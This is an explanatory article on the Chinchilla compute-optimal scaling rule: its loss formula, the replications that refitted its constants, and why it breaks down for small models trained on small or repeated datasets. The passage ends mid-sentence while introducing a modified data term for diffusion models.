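# Chinchilla scaling for small models on small datasets, and when extra depth stops helping

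## What the Chinchilla rule says and what it assumes

The Chinchilla rule is advice on how to use a limited amount of computing to train a language model. Under the rule, the model and its training text grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens (pieces of text) for every parameter (adjustable number). It is named after Chinchilla, a model that the AI laboratory DeepMind built to test the idea. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the rule from over 400 training runs, the shortest of which used about five billion tokens.

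Many people who train networks have far less text than that, such as a few years of support tickets or tens of thousands of labelled examples. They can train for longer only by repeating the data. Whether the rule still applies to them depends on what the DeepMind team measured and the conditions they attached to the rule.

### The basic quantities

A language model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can use. Chinchilla's vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. After "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

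The model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on its parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Training sets their values. The network predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the training procedure then nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. D is the number of tokens the network processes during training, counting repeats.

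The loss measures how well the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A probability of 0.44 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, so a loss near 10.4 means the model has learned almost nothing.

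An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. For instance, 1,000 examples processed 50 at a time make an epoch of 20 steps (Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*). A network trained for many epochs on a small dataset can overfit, meaning it fits the peculiarities of those texts. Its loss on unseen text then starts to rise while its training loss keeps falling.

A network's depth is its number of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. Its width is the number of values each layer carries for each token. In the transformer, the type of network DeepMind trained, a layer has roughly 12 times the square of the width in parameters, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters in the layers, and doubling the depth roughly doubles them. The network also has an embedding table, which holds one list of values for each token in the vocabulary. The smallest network in the DeepMind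 study had 8 layers and a width of 512, or about 25 million parameters in the layers and 16 million in the embedding table.

The compute budget C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) allowed for training. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments to the parameters, takes about four, so training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations in total. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six network sizes and came within 10% of this approximation.

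### The loss formula and the best split of a budget

For a given budget, a bigger model means less text and more text means a smaller model. To find the best trade, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed an equation for the final loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by finite size, because even a perfectly trained network of N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens, each seen once. The team fitted the five constants to their runs and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the data term by about 18%.

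The best split follows by ordinary calculus. The budget fixes D once N is chosen, because D = C/(6N). Putting that into the formula leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The size term falls as N grows and the data term rises, so the curve has a lowest point. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives the condition that holds there:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

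In words, the budget is well split when a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as a 1% increase in text. Substituting D = C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β)

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b, with b = α/(α+β)

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents a and b add up to 1, as they must, because N times D always equals C/6.

A model on this line is compute-optimal, meaning that no other split of the same budget gives a lower loss. The ratio D/N stays constant along the line only if a and b are both 0.5, which requires α = β. The rule's "equal proportion" therefore depends on the exponents, while the number 20 depends on A and B as well. The number 20 also accounts only for training compute. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that developers of small and medium-sized production models usually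 train them on more text than is compute-optimal, and do so deliberately. A smaller model costs less to run after training.

### Three ways of measuring the exponents, and a replication

Only one of the team's three methods uses the formula. In Approach 1, they trained models of several sizes, each for four different lengths of time. They then picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values and fitted a power law to those runs, which gave a = 0.50 and b = 0.50.

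Approach 2 is the IsoFLOP sweep. The team fixed nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOPs, trained models of many sizes on each, and plotted loss against size. They fitted a parabola to each U-shaped curve and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. Tracking how the best size grew with the budget gave a = 0.49 and b = 0.51. The true curve is not a parabola, as Czech and colleagues point out, and unless α = β it is also lopsided, so the parabola's lowest point falls slightly to one side of the true minimum. With the published Chinchilla constants and a sweep from one sixteenth to 16 times the best size, the estimated best size is off by about 4%.

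In Approach 3, the team fitted the loss formula to all the final losses at once. This gave a = 0.46 and b = 0.54, noticeably further from an even split. At Chinchilla's scale, the fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the team had used 20.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the discrepancy to the fitting. They had no access to the original losses, so they recovered 245 data points from a published figure, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. Fitting the same formula to 240 of them, they obtained

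L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

which brings a to 0.51 and the ratio back to about 20. The original fit had gone wrong because the optimizer stopped before it reached the best values, which one of the lead authors of the Chinchilla paper confirmed. Rounding did further damage. The published β of 0.28 was really 0.2849, and with 100 billion tokens that small difference inflates the data term by about 13%. The early stopping also explains why the original error bars were so narrow that, by the replicators' estimate, it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify them.

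| Method | a | b | Tokens per parameter at 400M parameters | At 67B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1: lowest loss at each budget | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20 | 22 |
| Approach 2: IsoFLOP sweep | 0.49 | 0.51 | 19 | 25 |
| Approach 3: loss formula, as published | 0.46 | 0.54 | 23 | 61 |
| Loss formula, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.49 | 24 | 18 |

The ratios in the last row are calculated from the refitted constants.

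The rule held up better than the formula in the replication. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested it another way after noticing that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the network shapes listed beside them. They refitted the formula with three ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

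The constants are much less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a fit to the same 245 points with nearly identical exponents (0.513 and 0.487). However, it finds that more flexible regression methods describe the data better than the formula does, and that letting the data exponent change with model size would be more accurate.

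Part of the difficulty comes from the equation itself. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that when every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters and α is close to β, the size term and the data term shrink at nearly the same rate. The runs then determine only a combination of A and B, so very different pairs of values fit equally well. The DeepMind runs are better than most in this respect, with ratios from 0.036 to 341 tokens per parameter. That range helps separate the two terms but does not determine their constants.

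### The tested range and the conditions attached

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their models as having 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, though their full list starts at 44 million parameters. They took the shape of each network from existing rules of thumb and varied only size and training length, so depth and width rose together through the list, ending at 47 layers and a width of 5,120. In the final comparison, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on almost every test for about the same compute. Both had 80 layers, but Chinchilla was half as wide. The rule therefore can't be used to decide whether a given number of parameters should go into more layers or wider ones.

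The formula fits worst at the low end of the range. Its errors in predicting loss were larger for runs under 10^21 FLOPs than for larger runs, and the fitting procedure, which discounts outliers, in effect gave those small runs less weight. The team also saw a slight curve where a power law should be straight, so a trend line drawn through the very small models gives a different answer from one drawn through the large ones. They offered this as one reason for their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 study relied heavily on models under 100 million parameters and recommended putting most extra compute into size (a = 0.73, b = 0.27). The team attributed more of the disagreement to that study's use of one learning-rate schedule for every training length.

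Embeddings make up about 1% of the largest model on the list and over a third of the smallest, so whether they are counted matters more for small networks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding a constant to every parameter count, which is roughly what including or excluding embeddings does, makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with compute. Multiplying every count by a constant changes the ratio too, but by the same factor at every compute level.

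The remaining conditions concern the data. Hoffmann and colleagues worked in what they call "the infinite data regime", where a run ends before it has used up the corpus. This let them report training loss instead of loss on unseen text, because a network's loss on tokens it has never processed is a fair estimate of its loss on new text. When data is repeated, this no longer holds, and training loss can fall while loss on unseen text rises.

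The Chinchilla team also repeated the IsoFLOP sweep on web text and on computer code, and got similar exponents (0.50/0.50 and 0.53/0.47). They concluded that their results do not depend on the dataset "as long as one does not train for more than one epoch". Chinchilla itself departed slightly from this condition, since it was trained for about 3.4 epochs on Wikipedia, which made up 1% of the mixture. The team left training for several epochs to future work.

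The same assumption shapes the formula, which has no term for overfitting. If D is fixed and N grows, the predicted loss keeps falling. There was already a hint in the data that this is too optimistic. Besiroglu and colleagues found five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar budgets. They left these runs, which the formula could not accommodate, out of their main fit.

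### An example with 10 million tokens

Suppose that someone has 50,000 texts of 200 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, and wants to train a language model on them from scratch. (The calculations in this example are the author's own.)

At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule gives a model of 0.5 million parameters. That is nearly 90 times smaller than the smallest network in the DeepMind study, and the dataset has 500 times less text than the study's shortest run. One pass over the data takes 6 × 0.5 million × 10 million, or 3×10^13, FLOPs, which is 200,000 times less than the smallest budget in the IsoFLOP sweeps. A single data-centre graphics chip can do that in under a second, so compute, the only thing the rule is designed to save, is hardly a constraint here.

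The loss formula also gives a value for N. At the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. With D fixed at 10 million and the published constants, D^0.28 is 91.2, so N^0.34 is (0.34 × 406.4)/(0.28 × 410.7) × 91.2 = 109.6, and N is about 1 million. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 3.71 + 4.50 = 9.90.

| Constants | Best N for 10M tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
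|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.0M | 10 | 3.71 | 4.50 | 9.90 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.2M | 8 | 3.50 | 4.16 | 9.35 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3M | 34 | 6.03 | 5.74 | 13.59 |

A loss of 9.90 is barely better than the 10.4 of uniform guessing over 32,000 tokens. The refitted constants describe the original runs better, but here they predict a loss well above 10.4, which cannot be right for any competently trained model. Some tokens are much more common than others in real text, so a model that stored only the frequency of each token would score below 10.4. That takes only 32,000 numbers, and 10 million tokens are plenty to estimate them.

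This happens because both power-law terms grow without limit as N and D shrink, whereas a sensible model's loss is at most that of uniform guessing. For a network with one parameter trained on one token, the published constants predict a loss of 819. The fitting would not have penalized this, since every run was far from the region where it matters.

The constants are specific to the tokenizer and text they were fitted to, so changing the vocabulary makes the predictions even worse. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, an embedding table only 16 values wide would use all 0.5 million parameters, so a model of this size would have a smaller vocabulary. With 1,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of 6.9, and even the published constants predict a higher loss than that.

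Extrapolating upward is also risky. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for alternative constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest budget in each set, these fits gave predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. The example above extrapolates much further, to a budget 200,000 times smaller than the smallest one measured, and the three sets of constants in the table, all derived from the same experiments, give best model sizes that differ fourfold.

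The loss formula therefore can't be applied to a dataset this small. The rule could still hold, because Approaches 1 and 2 found without the formula that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Small models might also have a best ratio of tokens to parameters, whether 20 or some other number, but this needs to be tested with small models and small amounts of text. Even then, applying the rule requires choosing whether D counts repeated passes over the same text. If the person with 50,000 texts trains for ten epochs and counts every pass, D becomes 100 million and the rule gives 5 million parameters instead of 0.5 million, although the dataset contains no new text.

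This gap has led to three views of how large a model such a dataset can support. Some researchers hold that the proportional rule still applies at small scale, but with a different number of tokens per parameter. Others hold that a fixed dataset sets a best model size, and that adding parameters beyond it worsens predictions on unseen text. A third group finds that larger models keep improving on the same data if training uses strong enough regularization, meaning techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.

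## The view that the rule holds at small scale with a different constant

Researchers who think the Chinchilla rule holds at small scale still say that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, with the exponents a and b both at 0.5. They think the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter can change, so it should be measured again for each kind of network, text and training method. Like the Chinchilla team, they assume that the text is fresh, with each token processed about once.

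### Karpathy's nanochat sweeps

A recent test comes from nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's set of short programs for training a chat model on one machine with eight GPUs. The user chooses only the depth. The width is 64 times the depth, so a 12-layer network is 768 wide. The number of parameters in the layers therefore grows with the cube of the depth, from about 49 million at 10 layers to 393 million at 20.

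Karpathy ran an IsoFLOP sweep that trained networks of six depths on each of four compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs (Wang, *Nanochat*, 2026), and published the results on GitHub on 7 January 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *Nanochat Miniseries v1* (2026), the best parameter and token counts each grew with compute to a power of about 0.5, and the best ratio was about 8 tokens per parameter at every budget. Karpathy then trained a family of networks with 10 to 20 layers in four hours for about $100. Karpathy wanted to be confident that small runs predict the result of a large run before paying for it, according to the notes reposted by Kostov in *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026).

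The sweep is small, but it can distinguish between the two exponents. Over a tenfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.5 moves the best depth from 12 layers to about 18, while Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 would move it to about 21. But nanochat's lowest budget is only about a sixth of the lowest in DeepMind's IsoFLOP sweeps, and its networks are about the size of DeepMind's smaller ones. It is therefore better evidence that equal growth holds under a very different training recipe than that it holds for networks of a million parameters.

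### Which parameters nanochat counts

The best ratio in nanochat later changed. Wang puts the compute-optimal value at about 10.5 tokens per parameter, which is now the default. Karpathy still trains one 24-layer network at a ratio of 8 to match the score of OpenAI's GPT-2 in the least time, because a larger network trained for a shorter run reaches that score sooner.

Both ratios depend on which parameters are counted. Nanochat's current ratio counts the matrices in the layers and the output layer, which turns the network's final values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It leaves out the input embedding table and the value embeddings, which are extra tables, one in every second layer, that add a stored list of values for each token. Looking up a row in a table takes almost no arithmetic, so these parameters barely affect the compute budget.

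The embedding tables do affect the total parameter count. A 24-layer network is 1,536 wide and has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so each table holds about 50 million parameters and the 12 value-embedding tables hold about 600 million. The layers hold about 680 million. The network has about 730 million parameters without the tables and about 1.4 billion with them, so the same training run has 10.5 tokens per parameter without the tables and 5.5 with them. Published figures for the value embeddings disagree. Wang puts them at 55 to 61% of all parameters, more than these dimensions give, while *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts them at only about 150 million.

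The right parameter count depends on its use. In C = 6ND, N should count the parameters that take part in multiplications, while the size term in the loss formula reflects how much the network can represent, which the tables increase. The two counts are close in all but the smallest networks DeepMind trained, so the choice mattered less in DeepMind's work. Karpathy announced the figure of 8 before the late January 2026 entry in nanochat's log that explains the present way of counting, so the 8 and the 10.5 may be based on different parameter counts.

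Wang also suggests that the Chinchilla formula predicts a low ratio at this scale. Under the published constants, the best ratio grows slowly with compute, roughly as C^0.096, so scaling a ratio of 20 down from Chinchilla's budget to nanochat's gives about 8. But 20 is the ratio the Chinchilla team used, and their formula gives about 60 at that budget with the unrounded published constants. At nanochat's budgets, the formula gives 19 to 23 tokens per parameter with the same constants, and 24 to 26 with those refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. So the formula doesn't explain nanochat's lower ratio, which more likely comes from the architecture, the text, the training method or the counting.

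### Why Kaplan and colleagues reached a different answer

The main evidence against equal growth in small models used to be the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas equal growth means about 3.2 times as many of each. Most of their networks were small, so small networks might have followed a different law from large ones.

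Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by recreating the OpenAI result and then removing its causes one at a time. They trained 16 sizes of network, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs on web text with essentially no repetition. Their lowest budget was about 1.25×10^16 FLOPs, nearly 500 times smaller than DeepMind's lowest IsoFLOP budget. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of about 600 billion tokens.

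| Set-up | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets | Best size projected to Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, recreated | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Output layer counted in compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 | 787 billion |
| Warmup matched to model size | 0.602 | 7 to 50 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to budget | 0.571 | 10 to 39 | 183 billion |
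| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 | 77 billion |

The number of parameters in the output layer is the network's width times the vocabulary size, and the network uses all of them for every token it processes. Kaplan and colleagues left this work out of their compute, perhaps because their networks used the same table for input and output. The omission has little effect in a large network. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, a network of 26 layers and width 1,536 has about 740 million parameters in its layers and 77 million in its output layer. A network of 3 layers and width 96 has 0.3 million in its layers and 4.8 million in its output layer, so leaving out the output layer hides over 90% of the work. Tiny networks then appear to use much less compute than they do, and they seem to perform best in the sweep when compute is limited. The error shrinks as compute increases,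 so the best network size appears to start too low and rise too fast.

During warmup, the first part of training, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps of warmup for every network, or about 1.6 billion tokens. A network of 5 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter would see only 100 million tokens, so its training would end during warmup. To do well, small networks had to train past the warmup, which took more text than would otherwise have been best. This raised the best amount of text at small compute budgets, so it grew slowly as budgets increased, and model size grew faster to use the rest. When Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter, the exponent for model size fell to about 0.6.

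Fixing the batch size, the number of tokens processed before each weight update, causes a similar problem. Kaplan and colleagues always used 524,288 tokens, so 100 million tokens give a network about 190 updates, which is too few to learn much. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate for networks of 5 million to 108 million parameters, along with a setting that controls how long past updates influence the optimizer. The best batch size grew roughly as N^(2/3), and the best learning rate fell roughly as N^(−1/3). With these settings the exponent became 0.497. On OpenWebText2, a second dataset, it was 0.518 without new tuning.

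At small budgets, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the best loss by as much as 0.5, but at large budgets neither made much difference. It is easy to train a network of a few million parameters badly with settings that suit larger ones, and the resulting losses look like a different scaling law. Karpathy had the reverse problem when settings tuned on 12-layer networks made 20-layer ones worse. Karpathy's write-up recommends checking every setting at the target size.

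These experiments also weaken Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation for the discrepancy, which was that Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for every training length. Matching the decay to each budget moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The set-up that reproduced the Chinchilla result kept the learning rate constant after warmup.

One remaining weakness is that Porian and colleagues tuned the settings for each model size by training on 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They think this is unlikely. The original settings already suited long runs of small networks, so new tuning would have helped those runs least. Their final ratio of 14 to 16 is also below 20. They count parameters much as nanochat now does, including the output layer but not the input table, so their ratio can be compared with nanochat's 10.5, which is also below 20.

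Equal growth also has some theoretical support. Porian and colleagues cite Paquette and colleagues, who derive an exponent of exactly 0.5 for a simplified regression problem and conjecture that the value is universal. They also cite Jeon and Van Roy, who use information theory to derive 0.5 for data generated by a two-layer network. Neither result is about language models, but both suggest that the exponent may not depend on details of the transformer.

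### Embedding parameters

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explain most of the dispute by counting alone. Kaplan and colleagues measured a network by its parameters outside the embeddings, and DeepMind measured it by all of them. The two counts don't grow together. If the width is always about 40 times the depth, the layers have 12/40 times the cube of the width in parameters, while the embedding table has the vocabulary size times the width. The embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of the layers:

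N_total = N_layers + γ·N_layers^(1/3)

With DeepMind's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, γ is about 47,500. The embeddings and the layers are then equal in size at about 10 million parameters each. When the layers have a billion parameters, the embeddings add under 5%. When the layers have 100,000, the embeddings are 22 times as large.

If the Chinchilla formula is right for total parameters, layer parameters follow a different exponent in a very small network. Nearly all the parameters there are embeddings, so the total grows only as the cube root of the layer parameters, and the size term A/N^α shrinks as if α were a third of its value. With the refitted constants, a = β/(α+β) is 0.51 for total parameters, and replacing α by α/3 gives 0.76 for layer parameters. The layer parameters must grow much faster than the text to keep the total growing in step with it.

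Pearce and Song then generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 network sizes across Kaplan and colleagues' range. Counting only non-embedding parameters, they fitted an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the published ones. They also trained five real networks of 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters on books, using 262 million to 524 million tokens. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 for total parameters and 0.74 for non-embedding parameters.

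This experiment is the closest of its kind to the situation of someone training at small scale, but it is narrow. The largest network is less than six times the size of the smallest, and each had a context of only 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257, an embedding table 16 values wide holds 0.8 million parameters, so the smallest network was almost entirely embeddings.

The two accounts mostly overlap. In both, part of the problem is that output or embedding parameters were left out of the parameter count, but Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues report that Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, and that 0.73 came from a later correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues used their own tuned settings but restored the long warmup and left the output layer out of the count, they got 0.717. So the published 0.73 was already partly corrected,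 and the parameter count explains only some of the remaining discrepancy.

### Tests at toy scale

Two informal experiments use networks small enough for one person to train. In *Do Scaling Laws Hold at Toy Scale?*, Kuttamath trained five transformers of about 100,000 to 10 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple stories in a young child's vocabulary. The loss L on held-out stories fell smoothly as the parameter count N grew, and the curve L = aN^(−b) + c passed close to all five points.

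That curve has three adjustable constants, so it can fit five points fairly easily. Every network also trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment shows that larger networks, up to 10 million parameters, do better on a fixed amount of text. It can't show whether size and text should grow together.

Giles came closer to testing the rule in *A quick(ish) Chinchilla check*. After training two GPT-2-style models on 40 tokens per parameter, Giles tried doubling both the model and the text instead. The larger models had a lower loss on held-out text, but the margin was small enough to be noise. They also had an advantage, because doubling both takes twice the compute of doubling the text alone.

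The loss formula implies a narrow margin. For a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, the refitted constants give a best ratio of 24 tokens per parameter and a loss of about 2.93. At the same budget, a ratio of 40 raises the loss by about 0.005 and a ratio of 8 by about 0.02. Because the loss is nearly flat around the best ratio, the constant is hard to measure, and an error in it does little harm.

### Curvature and fitting errors

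Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at high compute budgets than at low ones, which is a reason to doubt that small networks follow the same line as large ones. A line fitted to either small or large networks gives model sizes that are too large when extended to the other. Small networks should therefore need more than the 20 tokens per parameter found for large ones.

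The later measurements were lower, at 14 to 16 tokens per parameter in Porian and colleagues' tuned runs and 8 to 10.5 in nanochat. The tuned runs also lie close to a straight line over a roughly 2,000-fold range of compute. Before the corrections, the small networks in that study seemed to need far more text, up to 1,536 tokens per parameter. Settings that suited small networks poorly may also explain some of the curvature in the DeepMind runs, although nobody has rerun those experiments to check.

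The bias that Czech and colleagues found in the parabola fit may also affect nanochat, because they list Karpathy's write-up among the tutorials that use the method. A lopsided loss curve shifts the fitted best size by the same factor at every budget, which leaves the exponent correct and the constant wrong. If the sampled sizes are centred away from the true best size, and the distance changes from budget to budget, the exponent is wrong too. In one simulation, the centre drifted to three times the true value, which distorted both the exponent and the constant. On data from Meta's Llama 3 models, the parabola method gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did.

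Nanochat's design is prone to this kind of drift because it uses the same six depths at every budget. If parameters and training tokens grow equally, the best size roughly triples from the lowest budget to the highest, so the depths can't be centred on it throughout.

The constant is especially sensitive to measurement error. At a fixed compute budget C, the ratio of tokens to parameters is C/(6N²), so any error in the best model size N is squared. An estimate of N that is 15% too high or too low is enough to turn a ratio of 10.5 into 8 or the reverse. Going from 12 layers to 14 makes a nanochat network about 60% larger, so a 15% error is much smaller than one step in the sweep. Ordinary measurement error is therefore enough to explain the difference between Karpathy's two figures, though the change in counting may also have contributed.

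### Data quality

A harder objection to this view concerns the exponent as well as the constant. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, built 23 versions of a web dataset by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They trained over 2,000 networks of 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the loss formula separately for each version of the dataset.

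Across five filtered versions of the data compared in detail, the exponent a ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. At 0.30, a tenfold increase in compute should go toward about twice the parameters and five times the text, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute. At the compute used for Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the best ratios for different versions of the data differed by a factor of up to 182.

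The figure of 182 is doubtful. Llama 3.1's compute budget is about 4,000 times larger than that of an 8-billion-parameter network trained on 200 billion tokens, the largest sizes in the study. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed how far equally good fits can diverge over a much shorter extrapolation. Some of the fitted constants also look implausible. For text with exact duplicates removed, the fitted value of the unavoidable loss E is 0.05, compared with 1.7 to 1.8 in fits to the Chinchilla data. If E is badly wrong, other constants must be wrong to compensate, possibly including the exponents.

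Still, the study is a good reason not to carry a ratio from one dataset to another. Support tickets and medical notes differ from filtered web pages in vocabulary, repetitiveness and predictability. Even if parameters and tokens should still grow in equal proportion for such text, the ratio between them, whether 8, 10.5, 15 or 20, would have to be measured on it.

Repeated text may explain another disagreement. DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed the high value to the quality of the data. Porian and colleagues measured 0.518 on the same dataset, which has only about 30 billion tokens, and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated the data. If they are right, repetition can change the apparent best split between model size and data even with billions of tokens.

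For the dataset of 10 million tokens described earlier, a ratio of 8 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would raise the recommended network size from 0.5 million parameters to 1.25 million. Porian and colleagues' smallest budget corresponds to a best network of about 12 million parameters trained on 180 million tokens, which is 18 times as much text. Anyone training on only 10 million tokens would almost certainly make more than one pass over them, but the measurements behind this view cover only training with a single pass.

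## The view that a fixed dataset sets a best model size

Someone with 10 million tokens and plenty of compute can make more passes over the text or train a larger network. Researchers who hold this view think that both eventually stop helping. As network size increases, loss on unseen text falls to a minimum and then rises, because larger networks overfit more easily. Each dataset therefore has a best model size, which grows with the amount of unique text.

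### How much text a network needs to avoid overfitting

The idea goes back to the OpenAI study whose advice on compute the Chinchilla team later replaced. In the same study, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, also measured what happens when text runs short. They took subsets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens from a web dataset and trained networks of many sizes on them. They stopped each run when its loss on held-out text no longer fell, a practice called early stopping. One equation described most of the results:

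L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and D counts only unique tokens. The fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4×10^13 and D_c = 1.8×10^13.

The Chinchilla loss formula adds a size term to a data term, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in small and large networks. The OpenAI formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power, so it predicts that extra text helps large networks more. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the second pattern across five network sizes and four datasets of 100 million to 400 million tokens. The gap in loss between the smaller datasets and the largest one widened as the networks grew.

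The table shows what the OpenAI equation gives for a dataset of 100 million tokens (the author's own calculation).

| Parameters, without embeddings | Loss with 100M unique tokens | Loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| 10M | 3.65 | 3.29 |
| 100M | 3.51 | 2.76 |
| 1B | 3.48 | 2.32 |

The first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.38, the second by 0.13 and the third by 0.03. Meanwhile, the share of the loss due to having too little text grows from 3% to 50%.

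Kaplan and colleagues turned this penalty into a condition. Runs with different random seeds varied by about 2%, so they counted a network as free of overfitting if its loss was within about that distance of the unlimited-text value. That requires

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

For 1 million parameters, N^0.74 is about 27,500, so the network needs about 140 million tokens, or 140 tokens per parameter.

For a network of a million parameters, the OpenAI condition requires about 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. The Chinchilla ratio assumes a fixed compute budget, so training ends while more text would still lower the loss, because the same compute lowers the loss more in a larger network. The OpenAI condition has no compute budget and gives the amount of text a network needs if training continues until the loss stops falling. Its ratio is 5,000/N^0.26 for N parameters,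 which is about 23 at a billion parameters and reaches 20 at about 1.7 billion, so the two ratios are far apart only for small networks.

The condition also does not give the best model size. For 10 million tokens it allows only about 29,000 parameters, but a network well past that limit can have a lower loss than a smaller one. In the table, the 10-million-parameter network overfits more than the 1-million-parameter one but predicts unseen text better.

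Under the equation, loss can plateau as the model grows, but it can't rise. Kaplan and colleagues expected this, reasoning that with early stopping "larger models should always perform better". Their plots show that on the smaller subsets the loss stopped improving as the networks grew. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, read the same plots as showing that the loss eventually rises.

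The equation failed on the smallest subset, which had about 20 million tokens. The study's batches were so large that one epoch was only 40 updates, and the networks overfitted very early in training. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that so small a dataset might be "a different regime for language modeling". Porian and colleagues found that Kaplan's training settings suit small networks badly. Those settings may also explain the failure, since the usual 3,000-update warmup would last 75 passes over this subset. Either way, the equation is unreliable for the 10-million-token dataset described earlier, which is half the size of this subset.

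### Runs in which larger networks did worse

Later experiments did find that loss can rise as models grow. Kim and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on 200 million tokens. Increasing the parameter count tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The researchers tuned the number of epochs for each size, so the larger network did not do worse merely because it trained for too long.

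The largest set of runs comes from Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a text, instead of predicting the next one. In about 24,000 runs, the lowest loss each network size could reach on a fixed dataset first fell with size and then rose. They described this by changing the data term of the Chinchilla loss formula:

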